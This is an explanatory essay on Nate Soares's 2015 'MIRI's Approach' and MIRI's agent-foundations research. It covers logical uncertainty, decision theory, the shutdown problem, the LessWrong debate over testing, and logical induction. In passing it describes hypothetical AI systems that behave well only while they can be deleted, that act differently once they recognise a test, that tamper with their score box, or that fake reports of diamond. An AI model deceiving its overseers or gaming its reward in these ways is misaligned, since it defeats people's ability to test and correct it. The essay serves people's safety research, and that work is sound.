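# Nate Soares's "MIRI's Approach" (2015) and the case for theoretical research on idealized agents

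## What MIRI studied in 2015 and how it chose its problems

Nate Soares's essay "MIRI's Approach" explains how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, chose the mathematical problems it worked on. Soares published it on MIRI's blog on 27 July 2015. MIRI studied alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, and in particular the alignment of systems more intelligent than any human, which nobody yet knew how to build. Much of the excitement in AI at the time was about deep learning, the training of large neural networks by many small automatic adjustments. MIRI worked instead on the theory of idealized agents, a choice Soares defends in the essay. An agent here is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An idealized agent is a mathematical model that ignores limits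 on time and memory, so that researchers can study the principles of good reasoning alone.

### The institute and its fundraiser

MIRI was founded in 2000 and, according to its *Transparency and Financials*, was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that it cut back on public outreach that year and turned to mathematical research. On 1 June 2015 Soares, previously a research fellow, replaced Luke Muehlhauser, who had been executive director since 2011 and left for a research position at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser announced the change in a newsletter reproduced in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*.

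MIRI was very small in 2015. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show expenses of $1,652,563 that year, up from $947,787 the year before. In January the research team consisted of Benya Fallenstein, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March and Soares moved into management, so the team still had three researchers when the essay appeared. It had grown to six by the end of December, according to MIRI's review of the year (MIRI 2016).

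MIRI published the essay as part of a fundraising campaign. Interest in the risks of advanced AI had risen sharply since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and MIRI (2015) responded with a six-week summer fundraiser that had five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and thirteen explanatory posts for donors. Donors gave $632,011, the most MIRI had raised in a single campaign. The post just before "MIRI's Approach" made four background claims. MIRI summarized them as saying that humans have a general intelligence that present-day AI lacks, that AI could become much more intelligent than humans, that such AI would probably have a dominant advantage over humans, and that it would not be beneficial by default. Soares took all four as given and discussed what a small group of mathematicians might do about them.

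Soares began by limiting MIRI's share of the problem, assuming that the first smarter-than-human machine would be new software rather than, say, an emulation of a human brain. He thought that someone would probably reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them in a program before anyone completed an emulation, and that a highly reliable system would need at least some components built from the ground up for safety. He granted that the assumption could quite plausibly be false, and he endorsed research on the other routes. New software includes neural networks as well as hand-written programs, and Soares drew no further distinctions within the category. He also made no strong claim about how soon such systems would arrive.

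His other assumption was that MIRI should do technical work almost exclusively. It hired for ability in mathematics and computer science and left forecasting and politics to others, although Soares wrote that knowing how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it. He seems to have meant this, because when asked in a public question session in June which parts of reducing existential risk most lacked attention, he named policy work and international coordination, which he expected to be a lot harder during an arms race.

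### The technical agenda

The problems came from a research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had written some months earlier, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI later changed the title to make clear that this was one of several approaches to alignment, and "agent foundations" became the institute's name for its research on the basic theory of reasoning and decision.

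Four of the agenda's six topics fall under highly reliable agent design, the search for an agent that pursues whatever goals it has been given, even in situations its programmers didn't foresee. These four are logical uncertainty, decision theory, world-models, and reasoning about more capable agents. They received the most space because they offered the most questions mathematicians could start on immediately.

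The remaining topics are error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance concerns the mistakes that programmers will make. A toy version is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent switch itself off when someone presses a button but give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. Value specification is the problem of giving the machine the right goals. Nobody can write out human intentions in full, so the agent would have to learn them, and it could learn the wrong ones from examples. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels scenes of happy people as good. The simplest rule that fits such data may be that humans value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and an agent that learned this rule might build animatronic dolls.

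### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates it with the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. The definition of pi determines that digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time. It is still reasonable to assign a probability of 1/10 to the digit being 7.

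Standard probability theory has no room for this answer. Its rules, applied to mathematical statements, come to the following:

- A trivial truth, such as "0 = 0", has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same probability.
- For any statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

If the digit is in fact 7, then "the digit is 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic. For a reasoner who is certain of those axioms, it is equivalent to "0 = 0" and must have probability 1. If the digit is not 7, the same argument gives "the digit is not 7" probability 1. Substituting a trivial truth for A in the last rule shows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so "the digit is 7" must then have probability 0. A probability of 1/10 breaks the rules in both cases. Only a reasoner who already knows every consequence of their beliefs can obey the rules.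 Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating beliefs, covers only what to believe after a new observation. It does not apply when a mathematician finishes a long calculation, because she has observed nothing new about the world, yet she should still change her beliefs.

Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a ball that drops into a closed box, passes through a complicated machine and comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can model the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not that of someone who has the complete blueprint and can't trace the ball's path because the machine is too complicated. An agent faces this second kind of uncertainty nearly all the time, whenever it tries to predict where a plan will lead or what a piece of software will do.

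The difficulty is finding a general standard for such judgments, beyond assigning 1/10 in one easy case. MIRI names two properties that the standard should have. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. A computation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, so before anyone runs it, the probabilities of those two results should total at most 1. Second, probabilities should reflect observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should expect 3s and 8s equally often, though no one has proved that they occur equally often. Mathematicians routinely make judgments like this. Yuan notes that a reasonable first guess at the probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

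A natural repair is to let the reasoner also assign probability to impossible worlds, such as one where the digit is 4, and rule each one out when it finds a contradiction. The reasoner then needs an initial probability distribution over these worlds. When Soares and Fallenstein surveyed the candidates, they reported that no computer could even approximate one desirable distribution, and none of the others seemed fully satisfactory. They were unsure which properties the distribution should have, or which were possible. MIRI published its main answer, logical induction, in 2016.

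### Decision theory

Decision theory is the study of which choice is best given an agent's beliefs and goals. The obvious way to choose is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein point out that "what would happen" is unclear when the agent is a deterministic program, because such a program will produce exactly one action in a given situation. To compare that action with the alternatives, the agent has to reason about a world in which its own program outputs something it does not actually output, and there is no agreed account of what else would be different in that world.

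The prisoner's dilemma brings the difficulty out. Two players each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Let the agent's payoffs be these, and let the other player be an exact copy of the agent, running the same program on the same information:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats the copy's move as unaffected by its own choice will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the copy defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The copy runs the same program, so it defects too, and each of them gets 1.

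An agent that takes into account that the two moves must match will cooperate. The outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur, because they require the same program to give two different outputs, so the agent gets 2 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. Its copy also cooperates, and each gets 2.

Reasoning of the first sort is called causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they physically cause. Its defenders, including the philosopher David Lewis, accept the result but still hold that defecting is rational, because the agent's choice has no influence on the copy and defecting pays one more whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake. They think a good account of "what would happen" has to respect the logical connection between the two programs as well as the physical ones. The payoffs favour their view in this case, but they had no general theory to replace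 the causal one. They ask, for example, what should count as a copy, since the other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same move only 98 percent of the time. Weighting the outcomes by that figure gives 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 for defecting. But this calculation assumes that the 98 percent match would hold whichever way the agent chose, which is the point in dispute.

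Software is easy to copy, though exact copies may still seem a remote case. The agenda more broadly covers agents that deal with people or programs able to predict them fairly well, where the same issue arises in a weaker form.

### World-models and successors

A world-model is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The best-known formal models of learning, including Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI, place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel for observations and actions. But a real machine is part of the world it has to model, and Soares and Fallenstein had no precise statement of the learning problem such a machine faces.

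Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. A system would have to do this before it built or became a more capable successor. It cannot work out everything the successor will do, because the successor would then be no smarter. A general proof that the successor's reasoning is sound is also hard to get, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove the soundness of another system that reasons in the same way.

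### The selection question

According to Soares, these seemingly unrelated problems are all answers to the question MIRI used to find its research topics: what "would we still be unable to solve" if the challenge were far simpler? For example, the designers might have an enormous computer and only a very simple goal to achieve, such as producing diamonds. Any remaining difficulty could not be caused by slow hardware or the complexity of human values.

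The prisoner's dilemma clearly passes this test, because no amount of computing power would let an agent work out what its copy would have done. Logical uncertainty also passes if the computer is part of the world it reasons about. A big enough computer could calculate the digit of pi, but it could not run a complete simulation of a world that includes itself. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe an agent inside its environment as inherently facing logical uncertainty.

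The question turns up more problems than three people could study, and Soares applied three filters to the results.

A problem is *tractable* if researchers can do productive mathematics on it today. Much of the work of aligning a real system is not tractable, because nobody can begin it without a design for the system.

*Uncrowded* problems are those that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve along the way. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification, the mathematical checking of software, absolutely crucial, but the agenda leaves it out because an active community was already working on it.

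*Critical* problems are those that people must solve before they can safely hand the work over to machines. Capable AI systems will presumably do a good deal of AI research themselves, and Soares was content to leave them many technical problems. An automated engineer with poor eyesight, for example, could still make sound contributions to computer vision. Giving an unreliable reasoner the job of designing reliable reasoning is riskier, because the flaws it is meant to remove also affect its work, and riskier still if the system has a motive to deceive its programmers. People also need to understand a problem well enough to specify what they want. Someone who understands probability theory can tell a machine to find faster approximations to it and check the answer, but without the theory they could only ask for good ways of revising one's confidence and would have little means of judging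 the result.

The agenda also has a criterion that the essay omits, which is that problems should be focused. Solving them should help with aligned systems in particular and not just with intelligent systems in general. The choice of topics is most open to criticism on this point, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as generic AI theory. In the June question session, Soares went further and said that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner. He accepted this, writing that he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems that consist of nineteen years of hacks with a year of patches on top. That trade is good only if the theory applies to the systems that people eventually build.

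Soares regarded the three filters as usually uncontroversial. Before applying them, he asked what would remain unsolved in a far simpler case. He believed this question leads to problems whose solutions will help people design safer and more reliable AI, whatever its architecture, and he called that claim controversial.

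## The argument for solving problems in principle first

"MIRI's Approach" defends this claim with four premises. Three days after MIRI published the essay, Soares reposted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where it drew sixty comments. The longest objections under MIRI's own post came from Jacob Cannell, who had written on LessWrong about the brain as a general learning machine.

### Why testing is not enough

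Soares started from the premise that it is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. He granted that trial and error had led to many useful applications, and he considered extensive testing essential. But he did not think tests alone could give designers the high confidence they would need before running a superintelligent system in the real world.

Soares's evidence is an electronics experiment described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. He connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, proposed switch settings, scored each circuit on the physical board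 and bred new settings from the best. Because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise.

Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. But when the experimenters examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, they found that some with high scores did not oscillate stably. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were steady enough over a two-millisecond measurement to score well. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

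Soares's retelling is slightly wrong. He presents the absence of capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's timing, as a surprise, but Layzell had intended it from the start. The real surprise was the radio, which suits Soares's argument well because tests on a simulated board would have missed it unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. Bird and Layzell make much the same point, that experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant. Even the successful oscillators failed in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected, and some of the real ones stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

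The experiment is weaker evidence against testing in general. An ordinary laboratory instrument exposed the false oscillators, and the scoring rule plainly rewarded noise. A circuit also cannot recognize a test and change its behavior in response, whereas a more capable system might.

Cannell asked why developers should not test for safety long before a system became superintelligent, for example on a population of a hundred childlike AIs. As the population grew and became more intelligent, the developers would keep propagating the safest designs. The commenter Manfred gave two reasons why this might fail. While an AI depends on its makers, who can delete it, satisfying them would help it achieve almost any goal it might have. Good behaviour is then only weak evidence of good intentions, and repeating the test adds little. In the extreme case, where a well-meaning system and a merely prudent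 one are both certain to pass, even a thousand passes would not change the odds that the system being tested is well-meaning.

Manfred's other reason was that new abilities open up new actions, so an AI's behavior when it has few options doesn't settle what it would prefer if it had more. A childlike AI that wants stamps can only buy them. With human intelligence, it could take a job to pay for more, steal the money or get a printing press, and a superintelligent one could try to turn the whole Earth into stamps.

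Cannell replied that developers could raise AIs inside simulated worlds and control what they knew, so that the AIs would be unaware of having creators. He pointed to self-driving cars, which could learn and be tested in something like a realistic video game. Manfred agreed about cars. A car that meets something unfamiliar on a real road will carry on roughly as it learned to, but a more intelligent system will learn whatever the simulation left out and may then act very differently. It might also work out that it was in a simulation, particularly if nothing there could plausibly explain its existence.

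Soares endorsed an anonymous commenter's answer that tests of a weak system are useful only if developers can state safety properties that will still hold when the system has more resources. Cannell thought that strong guarantees might be impossible. He suggested that developers could instead measure how traits such as altruism changed as systems grew, and noted that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either. His suggestion is a reasonable account of what an experimenter can do, but it doesn't answer Manfred's objection, because a trend measured among dependent systems may not continue once they are independent.

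Testing a model by reading its written reasoning has become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The premise therefore looks sound, but it doesn't specify what kind of understanding is needed. Cannell said that good machine-learning researchers do understand their systems at a high level. Another commenter, David Krueger, replied that they understand how a network finds solutions but not the solutions themselves, which are what matter for safety. Studying trained networks directly might explain those solutions as well as a theory of idealized agents would, so Soares needed a further argument for the theory.

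### The box and the diamonds

The argument starts from brute-force solutions, which are procedures that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Soares's second premise is that nobody could yet create a beneficial AI even by brute force.

AIXI is the model of what a brute-force solution looks like. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It throws out the programs that contradict its observations so far and weights the others by simplicity, so that a program *n* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^−n. Suppose that only two hypotheses are left, of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 2^−10 to 2^−12, or 4 to 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions available, and each hypothesis predicts a score for each action:

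| | 10-bit hypothesis (0.8) | 12-bit hypothesis (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0 |
| **Action B** | 3 | 10 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 |

The agent chooses B, even though A is better according to the more likely hypothesis. The calculation uses only the predicted scores, so it works the same way whether the 10-bit program describes a factory or a chess game.

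AIXI weighs infinitely many programs and whole sequences of actions, so no computer can run it. Soares considers a version that limits the complexity of the programs. He imagines an indestructible box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. This version would become very good at answering, and if the box held conversations instead, it would become good at those too. In that sense, researchers already knew how to solve computer vision, language and any other problem where the task is to earn a score by brute force.

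The box has to be indestructible because the procedure searches for the sequence of actions with the highest score. If the agent could open the box, the highest-scoring sequence would very likely involve breaking in and fixing the score at its maximum.

Now suppose the goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each covalently bound to four others. The programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. Roughly, the program must model the world, predict the outcome of each plan and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contain. AIXI's method fails at the ranking step because its hypotheses are opaque programs that output predicted sensor readings. Part of a program may correspond to carbon atoms, but the agent has no way to find that part and count the atoms.

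Supplying a score, from a diamond-detecting instrument or a supervisor who presses a reward button, is not a reliable fix because the instrument and the button are physical devices that can be destroyed. Soares also doubted that rewards from a much less intelligent supervisor could always define correct behaviour for a highly intelligent system.

Even a program that could find the carbon atoms would face a further difficulty when its model of physics changed. It might begin with a model in which atoms are basic objects and later replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no basic object called a "carbon atom", so the program needs some way to keep pursuing the same goal. Soares observed that people manage this. They start at a middle level, with things like rocks and other people, and add deeper levels as they learn, without ever being sure they have found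 the deepest one. He knew of no formal account of how to do this.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suspected that the puzzle came from assuming unlimited computing power. An agent with no limits can derive everything from a single model at the level of atoms, so it makes sense to ask what happens to its goal when that model changes. An agent with limited resources never has one true model, but keeps several. It uses the detailed models only where the extra precision is worth the computing time, and builds them in terms of goals it already holds at a higher level. Soares had argued that spare computing power can't make a problem harder, since one can always leave it unused. Sotala agreed, but thought the assumption could still lead researchers to work on the wrong part of the problem.

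In Sotala's version, the designer must still make sure that the system connects the right arrangement of particles to its concept of a carbon atom, and that its goal keeps referring to that concept whichever model is in use. He expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve this, because any general AI would need a solution. If he is right, the problem fails Soares's own test of being uncrowded.

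Recent work on reading neural networks offers a partial check. These networks learn their world-models from data, and until recently most specialists thought that individual neurons, the simple units of a network, mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls his view a working hypothesis. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that they can describe concisely what neurons do and predict when they will fire.

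In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

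So researchers can now often locate a concept in a trained network, which nobody could do for AIXI's sealed programs. But the work grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs for each token, or fragment of text, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the methods carry over to models whose designs the laboratories keep private.

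Using a concept as a goal is harder than locating it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The diamond program has a much harder task than detecting text, because it has to measure how much diamond a predicted future contains, and the measure must stay accurate while a powerful search looks for plans that raise it. A neuron that responds to mentions of diamond would presumably also respond to a false report of diamond, so the easiest plan might be to produce the report. Shone and Dunlap also find that models reuse the functions of existing neurons when trained further, which is some evidence that concepts survive change, but further training is a much smaller change than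 the discovery of quantum mechanics. Sotala's expectation has so far held up for learning and locating concepts, but much less for using one as a goal.

### Building a system and building it safely

The failure in the diamond example matters only because of the argument's third premise, that someone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power probably lacks concepts that a practical design will need.

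Soares's main example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess, must be a hoax. In a calculating machine each step follows from the last by necessity, he wrote, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". There was indeed a person hidden inside the Turk, but Poe's argument was wrong. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess. It would lay out every move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, and then work backwards to find the best move. No machine could finish this calculation. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, searched only some of the possible lines of play and approximated the rest. It still used Shannon's ideas of a game tree and a search through it, ideas that a programmer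 who knew only what Poe knew would have lacked.

Soares said the same of probability theory. He wrote that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without it, using half-formed substitutes. But they would not have known, for example, to check whether a system had assigned zero prior probability to something, which would prevent the system from ever learning it.

Cannell rejected the comparison. He thought modern AI was more like computer graphics, where there is no right answer and engineers choose among endless approximations with different trade-offs. A graphics system combines a few simple principles with many special cases, and people judge new techniques by trying them because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse. He thought intelligence would be similar.

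Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact solutions and would be astonished if the answer did not involve a lot of statistical modelling. But he thought Cannell's argument would have misled people in the past. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from databases of logical statements with the help of many improvised rules, and their builders could also have said that the world was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others formalized probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertainty as a network of variables and their dependencies. This made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares believed that AI still lacked several tools as important as these models.

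Cannell disputed the history. He wrote that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In his account, hand-built systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, and neural networks eventually replaced them in most areas.

To find out where they disagreed, Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build a general AI, and asking how the AI modelled the world at many levels. Soares strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set the system up and then walk through how it would come to discover general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected to hear "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell predicted that the AI would use various kinds of neural networks, but thought the programmer would have "pretty detailed knowledge"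 of what the circuits were doing.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and their developers would have to give an answer close to the one Soares offered as an alternative to his own. Cannell was right about the method but too optimistic about how much developers would know. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand its networks' mechanisms, but according to Lindsey it has shifted over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

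The premise contains two claims, which the chess example conflates. One is that people need the missing concepts to build a general AI at all. Deep learning is strong evidence against this. Soares could fairly say that he had listed conversation among the problems solvable by brute force, so his argument allowed for a practical solution. But companies now also use trained networks as agents that act on real computer systems, and nobody had to work out how to write the diamond program first.

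In an account of MIRI's new research directions, Soares conceded that, as best he could tell, humanity does not need coherent versions of concepts such as optimization to "hill-climb its way to AGI" (MIRI, 2018). Hill-climbing means repeatedly keeping whatever small changes improve performance. He noted that evolution had produced human intelligence this way, without a model guiding the process.

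The other claim is that people need the concepts to build such a system safely, and MIRI used evolution as a warning. Selection for passing on genes produced brains that pursue things that only correlated with doing so in the past, which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. A network trained hard towards one target might likewise end up pursuing another. A commenter called Squark had made this argument to Cannell in 2015, using condoms as the example. Another commenter, V_V, replied that humans are the most populous large animal on the planet, so whatever they collectively pursue still closely resembles genetic fitness.

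V_V's reply shows that a mismatch need not be large, but it gives no reason to expect a small one in AI. The history of chess does not help either, since the worst a badly understood chess program can do is lose games. Probability theory is a better precedent, because checking for zero priors can find faults in a system that already works. This supports the claim that theory can make a system safer. It does not establish that safety is impossible without theory, and Soares claimed only that reliable design would be harder.

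### Foundations laid in advance

Soares's last premise is that people have often found the necessary concepts before the technology existed. He wrote that humanity is poor at predicting technology over the long term but has had reasonable success at developing theoretical foundations decades ahead when it put in enough effort. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once there were computers. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous foundation after philosophers and mathematicians had run into paradoxes about it for centuries. Shannon did something similar for chess. Soares added that MIRI's way of simplifying a problem is close to the standard practice of reducing one problem to another, which is central to the theory of computation and common in mathematical proofs.

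These examples show that such work can succeed, but not how often, because Soares lists no failures. The four successes could have come from five attempts or two hundred. Failed attempts to found a science are also easier to forget than successful ones, so a list drawn from memory will tend to make the method look more reliable than it is. Soares's exchange with Cannell includes one possible example of a failure. The builders of expert systems treated logic as the foundation of machine reasoning, but Soares says probability later superseded it in a whole class of uses.

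The successes also differ in how far ahead of practice they came. Turing and Church did their work before there were electronic computers. Kolmogorov's axioms formalized probability after people had been using it for centuries, and Shannon wrote about chess when computers already existed. MIRI's later examples also involved formalizing existing knowledge. In 2018 it cited Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could pass on his intuitions about them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell, who read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations. Kolmogorov had a working practice to formalize and Maxwell had a body of experiments, whereas MIRI in 2015 had no general AI to observe.

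One argument for the work doesn't depend on the success rate. Squark told Cannell that when the whole future of humanity is at stake, people should try every approach that isn't dangerous in itself. By that reasoning, a small chance of success could easily justify the salaries of three researchers. But this supports the theory only as one of several approaches worth trying, and Soares had made the stronger claim that solutions to these problems would "reliably be useful" however people eventually built intelligent machines.

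## What the research produced and how outsiders judged it

Fourteen months after Soares's essay, MIRI published the strongest result of its agenda. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for reasoning well about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and described a procedure that meets it. They call this a partial solution to logical uncertainty, and it is the kind of brute-force solution Soares had asked for.

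### A market in mathematical statements

The standard treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. Each day the reasoner posts new prices and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs, which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

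Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to prepare its orders for day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. The trader's holdings are valued under every combination of true and false statements that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

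Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless, since nobody has yet proved the statement. When a proof appears on day 10, the trader has ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10, and it makes another 50 cents every day after that. It never risked more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. The reasoner can prevent this only by letting the price rise towards $1.

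A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, the trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them must pay $1. A reasoner fails the standard if its prices keep allowing such profits, so meeting the standard forces its beliefs towards the ordinary rules of probability.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used a similar betting argument in the 1930s to justify the rules of probability. They held that rational beliefs should never let a bookmaker make a guaranteed profit. But their bookmaker may know mathematical facts that the reasoner doesn't, so only a reasoner who knows every logical truth is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided requiring such omniscience by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

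Finding suitable prices is hard because the traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices must be set with those orders in mind. One example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". It is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would settle the market. The definition therefore requires their orders to change continuously with the prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends this argument to many statements at once.

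The procedure merges the efficient traders into one giant trader, adding more of them each day. Each member has a budget, and those added later carry less weight. On day *n* the procedure searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain therefore never exceeds $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If a single efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its other members can lose only a limited amount. Since the giant trader's gains are limited, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

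### What the theorem guarantees

Each price converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. Theorems get probability 1, statements that can be disproved from the axioms get 0, and statements that can be neither proved nor disproved get a probability in between.

A reasoner could achieve the first two by waiting for proofs. Logical inductors can also predict theorems before their proofs are found. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless list of theorems, each much harder to prove than the last. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if its proof will appear only thousands of days later. Similarly, if the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. MIRI had wanted probabilities to fit both known logical relations and observed patterns, and both properties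 follow from the ban on exploitation.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. On the supposition that it will later consider a statement more than 95 percent likely, it now assigns the statement a probability of roughly at least 95 percent. This result is relevant to the problem of successors, where Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to proving that a successor can be trusted. Probabilistic trust avoids that obstacle, but the result covers only the inductor's own future beliefs, not those of a successor with a different design.

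None of these guarantees comes with a deadline, and no program can calculate the deadlines in general. If a program could calculate, for any provable statement, the day from which its price would stay within a given distance of $1, people could use it to decide whether any statement was provable, which no program can do in general. They would search for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after a deadline. Eventually they would find either a proof or a missed deadline, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1.

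The procedure is also too slow to be practical. It finds each day's prices by trying one candidate after another, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". Users also cannot direct it to work on a question that matters to them, such as a particular conjecture.

A more serious gap for MIRI's purposes is that the theorem doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent needs such conclusions to compare its options, so logical induction leaves the central problem of decision theory open.

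Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, addressed that problem directly. Under their rule, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would be best, given that its copies and any accurate predictor will arrive at the same one. It therefore cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. They could not find a "fair" problem (one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does) in which a rival theory did better, but they had no precise definition of fairness.

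Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recast the agenda as a single puzzle about how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. In one example, an agent that searches for proofs about its own program takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because it has proved that it would get nothing if it took the $10. That statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and a false premise implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and other alignment research to engineering, and they usually do not try to connect a puzzle to a particular failure of a real system.

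### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that in 2016 considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

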